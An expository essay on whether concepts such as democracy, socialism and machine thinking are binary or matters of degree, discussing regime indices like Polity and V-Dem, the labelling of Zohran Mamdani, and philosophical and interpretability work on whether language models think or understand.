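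To justify a binary category in this way, someone would have to make the same case for every feature on the list, and Collier and Adcock found nobody who had. As a counterexample, they note that most scholars still regard elections as democratic when the elected president rules by decree and bypasses the legislature. If only one feature is essential, the sensible formula is to multiply the sum of the other three by the essential one. Countries without it then score 0, and the rest score from 0 to 3.

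### Four tests and Botswana

Adam Przeworski and his co-authors sorted regimes into democracies and non-democracies because they wanted to find out whether democracy leads to things like economic equality and accountable government. A definition that already included these would make the question pointless. Their paper *Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996) therefore defines democracy narrowly, as a system that fills government offices through contested elections. It compares democracy to pregnancy, which can be more or less advanced although nobody is half pregnant, and concludes that democracy has "a natural zero point".

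A category can have a zero point and still be graded, however. Wealth has one, and people above it can be slightly or extremely wealthy. Alvarez and colleagues accept that some democracies are more democratic than others, but they deny that every pair of regimes can be compared this way. In their view, one dictatorship can't be more democratic than another, so they classify dictatorships by other features, such as whether they have a legislature.

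Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, extended this classification to 199 countries between 1946 and 2008. A country has to pass four tests to count as a democracy:

- Voters choose the chief executive, either directly or through a body that they elected.
- Voters elect the legislature.
- More than one party competes in the elections.
- Power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office.

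The fourth test, alternation in power, causes the most trouble. Botswana had held eight multiparty elections since independence in 1966, and most observers considered them free and fair, but the same party had won every time. Nobody could tell whether it would have given up power if it had lost. Cheibub and colleagues therefore coded Botswana as a dictatorship and flagged the entry as a possible mistake. They insist that Botswana was either a democracy or a dictatorship, not a semi-democracy, and that there was not yet enough evidence to tell which. Alvarez and colleagues likewise attribute unclear cases in general to bad rules or insufficient information, not to regimes being partly democratic.

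On this view, doubt about whether Botswana was a democracy is a matter of credence, like Emil's doubt about which politician the coin had picked. Botswana's ruling party lost an election in 2024, after 58 years in power, and handed over to the opposition. By the logic of the fourth test, the earlier governments elected under the same rules had been democratic all along.

Some unclear cases are different. Suppose several parties compete in a country where the government controls nearly all the television stations. We could know everything about the broadcasts and still be unsure whether the elections are really contested. The four tests do give an answer, but only because they don't cover television. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, object that the existence of two legal parties hardly guarantees real competition. They add that the test of alternation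 can err in both directions, since popular governments sometimes stay in office for a long time and rulers who manipulate elections sometimes lose them anyway.

### Democracy by degrees

Kenneth Bollen and Robert Jackman held that "democracy is always a matter of degree". Bollen defined it as the extent to which a political system minimises the power of the elite and maximises that of everyone else. Democracy comes in degrees under this definition, but, as Collier and Adcock observe, that can't settle a dispute with people who define democracy differently.

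Bollen and Jackman's stronger argument is that it is often impossible to name the date on which a country became a democracy. Even Alvarez and colleagues describe how democracy came to most of Western Europe in stages, as parties formed in the legislatures, more people gained the vote, and governments became answerable to parliament instead of the crown. Finland extended political rights almost all at once in 1906, while Norway did so very gradually. A single date is therefore more informative for some countries than for others.

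The political scientist Robert Dahl treated full democracy as an ideal that real countries only approach. He used the word "polyarchy" for actual regimes, and thought that dividing them in two imposed "a false Manichean orderliness" on the world. Regimes below any reasonable threshold differ enormously, and he warned that ignoring these differences leads to bad policy. For example, two repressive governments may deserve different treatment if one is releasing its opponents from prison and the other is arresting more of them.

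Elkins (2000), in *Gradations of Democracy*, tried to settle empirically whether graded measures or the binary approach favoured by Przeworski and his colleagues had greater validity and reliability. According to Collier and Adcock, who discuss an earlier version of the work, a researcher can compare validity by testing a well-established hypothesis with each measure and seeing which one produces results that make sense in light of the theory.

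Elkins examined how a country's regime affects whether it starts wars. Graded scores revealed step-by-step effects that a binary measure would have missed. He also examined political stability, where one cut-point could hide a relationship that appeared at another. He concluded that graded measures were better overall in both validity and reliability.

An invented example shows how much the cut-point can matter. Suppose researchers follow 300 regimes for ten years, and those in the middle of the scale are the most fragile.

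| Democracy score | Regimes | Regimes that collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10 |
| Middle | 100 | 30 |
| High | 100 | 10 |

If the researchers count the middle group as democracies, 20% of democracies collapse, compared with 10% of other regimes, and democracy seems to double the risk. If they count the middle group as non-democracies, the figures are reversed and democracy seems to halve the risk. If they split the middle group evenly, with 15 collapses on each side, democracy seems to make no difference. All three results are arithmetically correct, but none of them shows that regimes in the middle group are the most likely to collapse.

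### What a score of −2 means

Cheibub and colleagues accept that a binary measure may miss a relationship that a graded one detects. But they reply that Elkins assumed from the start that democracy is continuous, so it is unsurprising that more categories fit better. They add that many theories concern what happens when a country is a democracy, rather than when its score rises by a point.

Cheibub and colleagues also complain that nobody can say what democracy scores mean. Polity, a widely used index, rates countries on five components and combines them into a scale from −10 to +10. The components can combine in 1,512 ways, so countries with the same total may have little in common. Cheibub and colleagues question what we learn from Singapore's score of −2 in 1965. On Freedom House's scale of political rights, China improved slightly in 1978, and Bahrain had the same score in 1977 as Brazil,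 which was under military rule. Cheibub and colleagues think that none of these countries was a democracy and that it makes little sense to rank them.

The objection to opaque totals is sound, but it applies only to particular indices. Publishing the components, as Polity does, removes much of the problem, and Cheibub and colleagues consider the components the useful part. Their point about ranking dictatorships is less convincing. It isn't obviously nonsense to say that a dictatorship that tolerates opposition newspapers is closer to democracy than one that imprisons their editors, even if neither has ever held an election its ruler could lose.

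The best evidence for a binary measure is that regimes cluster at the extremes. In Polity, 71% of cases score either −7 and below or 7 and above, so a binary label loses less information than it would if scores followed a bell curve. This clustering also explains why different measures appear to agree so well. Polity correctly predicts 87% of the cases that Cheibub and colleagues classify as democracies, but only 65% once they exclude the cases at the extremes. The two graded scales also agree less with each other in the middle. All the measures, including the binary one, are therefore least dependable for the countries in the middle, whose status is disputed.

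The distribution of countries can also change. The political scientist Samuel Huntington treated democracy as binary in 1991, but five years later he saw a growing number of countries "somewhere in the middle" and preferred a continuum. Larry Diamond, another scholar of democratisation, found that the proportion of intermediate regimes doubled between 1990 and 1997. Anyone who relies on a gap between two clusters needs a graded measure to keep checking that the gap still exists.

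### Choosing for a purpose

Collier and Adcock think that appealing to the concept of democracy itself cannot settle whether it is graded or binary. How researchers should understand the concept depends partly on how they intend to use it. Those who study transitions to democracy as events need a cutoff between democracies and other countries, and those who ask whether presidential democracies are less stable than parliamentary ones must first decide which countries are democracies.

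The democratic peace is the hypothesis that democracies rarely fight one another. One explanation is that each government recognises the other as a democracy and expects it to settle disputes peacefully. If so, researchers need to use the governments' own division between democracies and non-democracies, even if countries are spread evenly along a scale of democracy.

Most of these purposes also allow a graded alternative. A researcher can treat democratisation as a series of thresholds, or ask whether presidential government is riskier in weak democracies than in strong ones. Collier and Adcock recommend reporting how the findings change with the threshold, which also makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever threshold gives the result they want.

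Labels can contain information that a total score leaves out. Suppose three countries each lack a different one of these features: votes for women, freedom for all parties to compete, and civil liberties. Each country scores 2 out of 3 on an additive scale. Political scientists have called such regimes "male", "controlled" and "illiberal" democracies, respectively, and these names identify what is missing. Reporting separate scores for each feature would also identify it, as it did for Ana, Ben and Cara.

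### V-Dem's line at 0.5

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes both scores and labels. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators on subjects such as clean elections and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of its main components, and the other half comes from multiplying them, which is a compromise between adding features and requiring all of them. A country can partly offset a weakness with strengths elsewhere, but a very low score on one component greatly lowers its overall score.

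Lührmann and colleagues use V-Dem's data to sort countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. To count as a democracy, a country must hold real multiparty elections that are free and fair, and it must score above 0.5 on the index. A liberal democracy must also meet conditions concerning the courts, the rule of law and limits on the government.

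The 0.5 cutoff is hard to justify, and the researchers who proposed it have called it "admittedly arbitrary", according to Kasuya and Mori (2019) in *Better Regime Cutoffs for Continuous Democracy Measures*. They looked for the cutoff on the index that best reproduced an independent binary classification and, leaving aside V-Dem's other two conditions, arrived at 0.42. Lowering the cutoff to 0.42 raised agreement with that classification only from 91.2% to 92.8%, because most countries score far from either value. But it reduced the share of the binary dataset's democracies that fell below the cutoff from about 19% to 11.5%.

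The choice of cutoff can change whether a country near it counts as a democracy. Specialists generally regard the Philippines as a democracy from independence in 1946 until Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972. With a cutoff of 0.5, it counts as an autocracy throughout that period, while with a cutoff of 0.42 it counts as a democracy in eight of those years, in three separate spells. Kasuya and Mori advise researchers not to divide continuous measures into categories unless they have to. Their own cutoff is also only as reliable as the classification they tried to match, which they found contained an error about the Philippines.

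V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026) uses scores to track trends and labels to count countries. It counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Thirteen of the democracies and eight of the autocracies are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side, so the number of democracies could be as low as 74 or as high as 95. Nord and colleagues call these countries a "grey zone". The term describes uncertainty about their scores, not countries that are half democratic.

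The report also shows how much regional figures can change when a large country moves from one category to another. In 2025 the United States went from being a liberal democracy to an electoral one. Mainly as a result, the share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82% to 42% in a year. The more detailed component scores show that legislative constraints on the American government lost a third of their value, while the electoral components remained stable.

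Counting countries by category can also make a decline in democracy look like progress. The number of electoral democracies rose from 46 in 2009 to 56 in 2025, but Nord and colleagues warn against celebrating this rise because the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 to 31 over the same period.

### What "socialist" describes

"Democracy" usually describes a country's political system. "Socialist" can describe an economy, a party, a policy or a person, and a feature that makes one of these socialist may be irrelevant to another.

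Applied to an economy, "socialist" usually refers to who owns the factories, land and banks. In 2015 the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, told an American audience that Denmark was a market economy, far from a socialist planned one, despite its high taxes and generous welfare state. Americans who had called it socialist were mostly thinking of its policies.

A party can be socialist in its name, its history or its programme. Until 1995, the British Labour Party's constitution committed it to common ownership of the means of production. The party then replaced that commitment with a text describing itself as "a democratic socialist party". If being socialist requires a commitment to common ownership, Labour stopped being socialist when it adopted that description.

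Single policies are even harder to label. In the 1880s, Otto von Bismarck's government in Germany introduced public health insurance, and the Prussian state bought up private railways. But Bismarck had banned socialist organisations, and he hoped social insurance would draw workers away from them. A policy that many socialists support is therefore weak evidence that the person proposing it is a socialist.

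A person may be called "socialist" because of their membership of an organisation, their beliefs about the ideal society, or their programme for the next few years. Membership of a socialist party is binary, but beliefs and programmes can differ by small steps. A politician may hope for public ownership of everything in the long run but propose only cheaper buses for now.

### Ownership and left-right scores

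A common definition calls an economy socialist if most of its means of production are socially owned, whether by the state, local communities or the workers. This share is a matter of degree, but "most" sets a threshold. On this definition, an economy in which the state owns only a railway and a bank is not socialist to any degree, just as a party with a few seats does not have a majority.

The threshold would be more than a convention if economies behaved differently once social ownership became dominant. The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued something close to this. In the communist economies he studied, one-party rule, state ownership and central control reinforced one another. Managers knew the state would rescue loss-making firms, so they had little reason to limit their demand for materials and investment, and shortages became chronic. A few state-owned firms in a market economy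 don't have this effect. Kornai's argument supports treating socialism as a bounded whole, and it provides a mechanism, which Sartori's version lacked, and a prediction that researchers can check.

However, Kornai's argument concerns a combination of ownership and one-party rule. It has little bearing on a democracy in which worker-owned firms compete with one another, which many socialists would prefer. The boundary can also be as hard to date as the start of a democracy. Private business in China has grown over the decades since 1978, and no single year stands out as the one in which social ownership stopped dominating.

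Political scientists usually place parties on a left-right scale. The Manifesto Project, which has collected election programmes from dozens of countries, has coders divide each programme into short statements and assign them to categories. Its standard score is the percentage of statements in thirteen right-wing categories minus the percentage in thirteen left-wing ones. The score runs from −100 for a programme made up entirely of left-wing statements to +100 for one made up entirely of right-wing statements. Nationalisation and economic planning count as left-wing, but so do peace and more spending on education.

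Two parties can therefore get the same score for very different reasons. In this invented example, the remaining statements in each programme belong to neither side.

| | Ownership and planning | Welfare, education and peace | Right-wing statements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 20% | 10% | 10% | −20 |
| Party B | 0% | 30% | 10% | −20 |

Only Party A has much claim to be socialist under the ownership definition. The score also measures how much space a party gives to a subject, not how much change it wants, so a one-sentence promise to nationalise every bank counts the same as a one-sentence promise to nationalise one.

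Left-right scores are more useful than the label "socialist" for predicting which parties will form a government together, since parties far apart on the scale seldom do. But a party's position on ownership is a better guide to whether it will nationalise a bank, since the overall score can't distinguish Party A from Party B.

### A contested label

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept, with art and democracy among his examples. Such a concept has several parts, which people can weigh differently, and applying it involves a value judgment. People recognise that others use it differently, and they defend their own use with reasons. Gallie thought these disputes can be genuine even though no argument will end them. Two admirers of democracy, for example, may agree about how a country is governed and still disagree about whether equality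 or the power to remove a government matters more.

"Socialist" fits Gallie's description well when socialists argue among themselves. A supporter of worker control may deny that the Soviet Union was socialist because its workers controlled very little. But Gallie was thinking of words that people compete to claim, and "socialist" is also used as an insult, for example to discredit a tax increase. Both admirers and critics of socialism have a motive to stretch or narrow the word, depending on whether the example is Denmark or the Soviet Union.

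The use of "socialist" as praise or as an insult affects how we should interpret the label, but it doesn't make socialism a matter of degree. Two voters could define "socialist" by the same exact threshold of ownership, even if one means it as praise and the other as an insult. They would agree about which cases are socialist and disagree only about whether socialism is good.

The campaign of Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York in January 2026, led to a dispute of this kind. After Mamdani won the Democratic primary in June 2025, President Donald Trump called him a "100% Communist Lunatic". Mamdani answered that he was not a communist. He calls himself a democratic socialist and belongs to the Democratic Socialists of America. His programme included a rent freeze for about a million regulated flats, free buses, free childcare, a trial of five city-owned grocery shops, and higher taxes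 on companies and the rich.

People who consider "communist" a fair or nearly fair label point to his long-term aims. In 2021 he told young members of his organisation that "seizing the means of production" was an end goal, although it lacked wide support at the time. Those who accept the label argue that a mayor has limited powers, so a modest programme may show only what he can do in office. They also see the rent freeze and the city-owned shops as steps in the same direction.

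His defenders reply that voters should judge him by his proposals. These would leave almost all of the city's housing and businesses in private hands, and five public grocery shops are no more communist than the state-run liquor shops in Pennsylvania and Utah. He sought office in a contested election, which the governments best known as communist did not allow. Some people on both the left and the right doubt that he is even a socialist. They think "social democrat" better describes someone who wants a market economy with higher taxes and more public services.

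Mamdani's defenders are right about his programme, which falls far short of any threshold based on ownership. His 2021 remark is evidence about his aims, but sharing one aim with communists doesn't make him a communist, since many democratic socialists also want social ownership. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether "socialist" should describe a politician's ideals or his plans. Calling Mamdani a socialist to some degree would not resolve it, but scoring his ideals and his plans separately would at least show which one is in dispute.

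## Whether thinking is all or nothing

Voters who disagree about whether Ana is a socialist can at least look up her proposals, but the two colleagues who watched a chatbot solve a scheduling puzzle have no agreed facts to consult. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up their question in 1950. According to Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, he rejected the question "Can machines think?" because answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think".

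Instead of asking whether machines can think, Turing proposed a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. A computer then takes the place of one of them, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. This replaces a yes-or-no question with one about how often the interrogator is wrong. Turing expected that by about 2000, a computer would fool an average interrogator roughly 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

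Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. This prediction is about how people use a word, so it could come true without any discovery about machines. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and they didn't settle this by studying how the machines move. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later said that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Turing has been half right so far, since people do say that machines think but others still contradict them.

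### One quality at a time

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the question was easier to answer in parts. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he proposed considering beliefs, knowledge, intentions and wants separately "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind". He held that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something if this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, a programmer can sometimes find a fault by asking what false belief would explain a program's behaviour, and then looking for the code responsible.

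In his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), McCarthy gave a short answer to whether machines think: "Yes, but not much at present." He thought the machines of his day had little minds that differed from one another. He thought most machines that solved problems had beliefs, but few had beliefs about beliefs, and humour seemed much harder to model. He refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

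"Not much" can mean that a machine has few mental qualities or that it has them only slightly, and McCarthy's method supports the first reading. His best-known example was a thermostat, which he credited with beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle recalled asking him which beliefs it had. McCarthy named three: that the room was too hot, too cold or just right. On this account, a thermostat has very few beliefs, but it either has a particular belief or doesn't.

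Searle told the story of McCarthy ascribing beliefs to a thermostat as an example of exaggerated claims about computers. But McCarthy had chosen the thermostat because its behaviour is easy to understand without mentioning beliefs. "It believes the room is too cold" conveys no more than "its switch is closed", so ascribing the belief is legitimate by his standard but almost useless. Ascribing beliefs becomes useful for machines whose workings are too complicated to follow.

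### Half-way minds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a single mental quality, such as understanding, can come in degrees. He used the word "sorta", as in "the program sorta understands the question", for cases where fully attributing a mental state would overstate what is there and denying it outright would understate it. One of his examples is a young child who says "Daddy is a doctor". She knows that doctors help sick people, but may not know that they need qualifications or that a doctor can be off duty. It would be odd to name a particular day when she began to understand the sentence.

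Dennett thought that evolution must also have produced creatures that "sorta" thought. Human beings think, but their earliest single-celled ancestors did not. As in Dawkins's line of ancestors, each generation differed only slightly from the last, so it is hard to believe that a mother who didn't think at all had a child who fully did. Dennett argued similarly that the brain is an intelligent whole made of less intelligent parts, which consist of still simpler parts, down to cells that a machine could replace.

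The step from mother to child is the tolerance premise of the sorites paradox, and an epistemicist would reject it. Another objection is that small changes in a structure can abruptly change what it can do. Builders add stones to an arch one by one, but it can't stand without scaffolding until the last stone is in place. Dennett's side can answer that evolution has no builders to put up scaffolding, and that most evolved abilities were useful in cruder forms. A patch of light-sensitive skin, for example, can warn an animal of a shadow. Cruder forms of memory and planning were plausibly useful too. Dennett's argument therefore makes half-way minds likely in the history of animals, but chatbots are not part of that history, and the argument doesn't show where a chatbot would fall between having no mind and having a full one.

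The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that thought emerged gradually but doubted that anyone could describe the middle of the process. He thought we have words for mindless nature and for minds, but none for what lies between. He also held that a belief that it is raining depends on many others, such as that rain is wet and falls from clouds, so anyone who ascribes one belief ascribes a whole network. If he is right, McCarthy's method fails, because a thermostat can't have exactly three beliefs.

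### A missing condition

Many people who deny that machines think have a simpler argument than Davidson's:

- Nothing thinks unless it meets a certain condition, such as understanding meaning, being conscious or having a living body.
- The chatbot does not meet this condition at all.
- Therefore, the chatbot does not think at all.

Searle's version, published in 1980, is about understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, even though he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program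 handles symbols by their form and understanding requires knowing what they mean.

Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". Dennett objected that the story seems convincing only because readers picture a slim rule book. A program that could hold a conversation would be so vast that a man following it by hand might need many lifetimes to produce one reply, and what he noticed along the way would be poor evidence about the whole. The main question is whether the man's ignorance is evidence about the system he is running, given that a person can understand Chinese even though no single brain cell does.

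Searle thought that understanding came in degrees. He wrote that he understood stories in English, French ones less well, German ones less still, and Chinese ones not at all. He said that a computer's understanding was "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German. So someone can hold that thinking is a matter of degree and still deny that machines think at all, provided that machines have none of what thinking requires.

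The argument works like the formula for a democracy with one essential feature, which adds up the other scores and multiplies the sum by the score for that feature. Suppose someone scores a chatbot 8 for knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 5 for planning, and treats understanding of meaning as an essential feature scored from 0 to 1. If the chatbot understands nothing, the total is 20 × 0 = 0. If it understands language as well as Searle understood German, say 0.3, the total is 20 × 0.3 = 6. Whether the chatbot understands nothing or a little then matters more than any dispute about the other scores.

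Bender, a linguist, applies a version of the argument to today's chatbots. She begins with ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into a question about why the user thought so. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise it understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender holds that the programs behind current chatbots are more complex but still only manipulate linguistic form.

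She also explains why they seem to do more. Readers use what they know about an author to infer what he or she was trying to convey, rather than finding the meaning in the words alone. This requires them to imagine the author's mind, and they do so by reflex, even when a machine produced the text and there is no mind behind it.

Readers would imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text whether or not there was one. That is a good reason to distrust the impression that the chatbot thinks, but it doesn't show that the impression is false. The argument that it doesn't think rests on the claim that it handles only the form of language, and that claim needs evidence about the machine.

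### Meaning, consciousness and a living body

Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, learn by predicting how texts continue. What a system was trained to achieve does not fully explain how it achieves it, so this training does not show that the models only predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call that inference the redescription fallacy. Later training also rewards models for other things, such as helpful answers.

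Millière and Buckner describe how researchers can test whether an internal state represents something. The state has to carry information about the thing, the system has to use that information, and there has to be a standard by which the state can be wrong. For example, a model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may have a state that records whether the subject is plural. Researchers check whether they can tell from the state if the subject is singular or plural, and whether erasing that information makes the model choose the wrong verb.

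A model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello passed a test of this kind. When researchers altered the part of its internal state that corresponded to one square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Further work suggested that the model had a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflicted, rather than a single, consistent picture of the board, so if it represents the board, it does so only partially.

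Whether the condition of meaning is binary depends on the theory of meaning. On one theory, a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers links its present use to the occasion when someone first gave it. This makes the condition close to all or nothing, but also easy to satisfy. Someone who knows nothing about Feynman except that he was a physicist can still talk about him, and some philosophers think that a language model's words can refer in the same way. Others object that a speaker must intend to use the name as other people do. On a second, more demanding theory, understanding a word means using it in the right inferences, which a system can do to a greater or lesser degree.

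Consciousness is a more promising sharp condition for thinking, although philosophers disagree about whether it has degrees or borderline cases. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. But to conclude that these models are unlikely to think, one must also assume that thinking requires consciousness. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject definitions of reasoning that exclude unconscious inferences, such as those that let someone wake up with the solution to a problem.

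The case for requiring a living body comes from biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the detailed workings of living things that maintain themselves. Its defenders argue that brains evolved to process information and keep a body alive with the same machinery, which a silicon chip can't easily copy. Being alive has borderline cases, such as viruses and brain death. Having a body is even more a matter of degree, since engineers can give a chatbot a camera, then an arm, then wheels. But today's chatbots are clearly not alive, so the borderline cases give no reason to think they meet the requirement.

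The weaker premise is that thinking needs a living body. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use the example of a pen-pal. After years of letters, we would be sure that the pen-pal had a mind without ever having seen a body. They think it would be arbitrary to withdraw this judgement because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. The letters would still be weaker evidence of a mind, since we know that human letter-writers have brains like ours and would need other grounds for thinking that a machine has a mind. But this affects how confident we should be that the pen-pal thinks, and doesn't show that thinking requires a body.

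### Levels of understanding

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue that cognitive abilities lie on a continuum and vary even among human beings. They call it a misconception that thought and cognition are binary. As they describe it, people who hold this view believe that a machine either has an ability at a human level or lacks it entirely, so they treat any task that people can do and a model can't as proof that the ability is absent.

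One view combines two claims, that an ability is all or nothing and that having it means performing like a human. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. Whether an ability is binary or a matter of degree, a failure doesn't prove that someone lacks it completely. A person who can add, for example, will still make mistakes when tired.

Variation among human beings is also weaker evidence for degrees of thinking than it seems. Robins and penguins differ in many ways, but both are fully birds. Similarly, people could vary widely in their skill at reasoning and still all be fully thinkers. To show that thinking itself has degrees, a gradualist needs cases that have some but not all of what thinking requires.

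Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for such cases inside the models. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels by the mechanism that makes the connections:

- Conceptual understanding, in which one internal state unites many descriptions of the same thing.
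- State-of-the-world understanding, in which the model connects such states to represent facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- Principled understanding, in which the model replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

The main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. Researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model received a description of the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, or a picture of it. The pattern was strongest only for that bridge, so it didn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affected what the model wrote and didn't merely accompany the topic.

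Arithmetic illustrates the highest level. A model could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, or it could learn a way to add. Only the second would help with a sum it had never seen. Researchers discovered that some models move from storing answers to learning a method during training. For a long time, such a model does little more than memorise its examples. Then it abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly, and it usually becomes simpler inside as it does so.

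This sudden change partly supports both sides. It shows that a system can reach one level without reaching the next, as a gradualist expects. But the step from stored answers to a general procedure is about as close to a natural boundary as anyone has found inside these models, so a defender of sharp categories could say that only models that have taken it understand addition. Beckmann and Queloz's three levels are better described as an ordered set of yes-or-no questions than as a smooth scale.

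The questions also need separate answers for each task, because a single model can use a general procedure for one problem, a stored fact for another and a shallow rule of thumb for a third. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanisms handle a given task, and don't assign a level to the model as a whole. The colleagues could find that the chatbot used a general method to solve the scheduling puzzle but recited the explanation it gave afterwards.

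Searle would not accept that any of this is understanding. He would say that a pattern that responds to descriptions of a bridge is another symbol that the machine manipulates according to its form. Beckmann and Queloz give evidence against the claim that models only count which words occur together. But only people who already agree that understanding consists in making the right connections would take it as evidence that understanding comes in degrees.

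### Lower bounds and whole hogs

Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similar position by asking how much each mental state requires. They call people who ascribe at least some mental states to language models inflationists and those who reject all such ascriptions deflationists. They favor a "modest inflationism" that allows ascriptions of beliefs and desires, which on some accounts require little. They are more cautious about consciousness, which requires much more.

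Grzankowski and colleagues use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of belief. On this account, a system believes that the shop is shut if it has an internal state with that content, and the state plays the role that beliefs play in ordinary explanations. For example, the state might combine with a desire for milk to make someone go elsewhere. Human beliefs may involve more, including feelings and self-awareness. Grzankowski and colleagues describe conditions like Fodor's as lower bounds, and they think that a state that meets only these conditions is still a real, if minimal, kind of mental state.

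A deflationist can object that this argument works only because it defines "belief" in a way that is easy to satisfy. Defenders of the argument reply that Fodor's conditions are not arbitrary, because they pick out something that explains behaviour in both people and machines. This is a fair reply if states that meet these conditions do explain a model's behaviour, which has to be shown for each model. Millière and Buckner note that models often change their answers when a user rewords the question, which makes it doubtful that the models have stable beliefs.

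Modest inflationism replaces the single choice between a full mind and no mind with a separate yes-or-no question for each mental state, much as McCarthy did. Each question is still binary because a lower bound is also a threshold.

Millière and Buckner find that definitions of reasoning also range from strict to lenient. Under one of the strictest, a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, which seems to require beliefs and some awareness of them. A less strict definition requires internal steps that follow a logical rule whatever the subject matter. The most lenient, designed with animals in mind, allows flexible judgements of similarity that follow no strict logic. They conclude that the case that language models reason is weak under the strict definition and grows stronger as the definitions become more lenient, and that some of the dispute may be about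 words.

In *Going Whole Hog*, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots have a whole network of mental states, not just some of them. Their argument starts from users' reports that chatbots answer questions, which they take to be literal and reliable. Answering a question requires knowing or believing something and intending to convey it, and those states require others. Cappelen and Dever share Davidson's premise that mental states come as a package. A critic can use the same premise to argue that if a chatbot lacks one essential part of the package, it has none of the rest and doesn't really answer questions.

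Whether thinking has degrees and whether any machine thinks are separate questions, so someone can believe both that thinking is all or nothing and that machines think.

### What a scale leaves open

Gradualism, the view that thinking comes in degrees, doesn't imply that machines think at least a little, because a scale can have a zero. Eyesight ranges from a pilot's to that of someone who can only tell light from dark, but a stone has none. Searle accepted that there is a scale and placed computers at zero on it. To show that he was wrong, a gradualist has to find something that a machine has and that counts towards thinking.

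Avoiding a zero can also make a scale of thinking too inclusive. If the scale includes thermostats, then nearly every machine thinks to some degree, and it is uninformative to say that a chatbot does. It is more useful to say how far the chatbot is above the thermostat, and in what respects.

Differences of degree can also add up to a difference in kind, and denying this would repeat the continuum fallacy. A thermostat has three beliefs, while a person has many, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, which make lying and teaching possible.

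### A yes in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. As Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctorate-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few people ever make. They judged that leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and held that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

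Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a passage concluding that generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards", a binary verdict based on graded evidence. The argument starts from an informal definition on which a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". "Almost all" sets a threshold for the share of tasks, as "most" sets one for a share in the definition of a socialist economy. A model that can do 93 of 100 such tasks is generally intelligent if "almost all" means at least 90, but not if it means at least 95. Critics can also dispute which tasks belong on the list.

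Chen and colleagues defend calling machines generally intelligent, and their defence is good. We call people generally intelligent without asking for a profile of their abilities, and we don't deny that a physicist is generally intelligent because she can't do advanced number theory. It would be unfair to hold machines to a stricter standard.

The label "intelligent" works well for people partly because human abilities usually occur together. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost certainly also point to a cat's ear, so knowing that she is intelligent lets us predict much of what else she can do. Machines may have some abilities without the others that usually accompany them in people. The label would then be just as true of machines, but we could predict much less from it.

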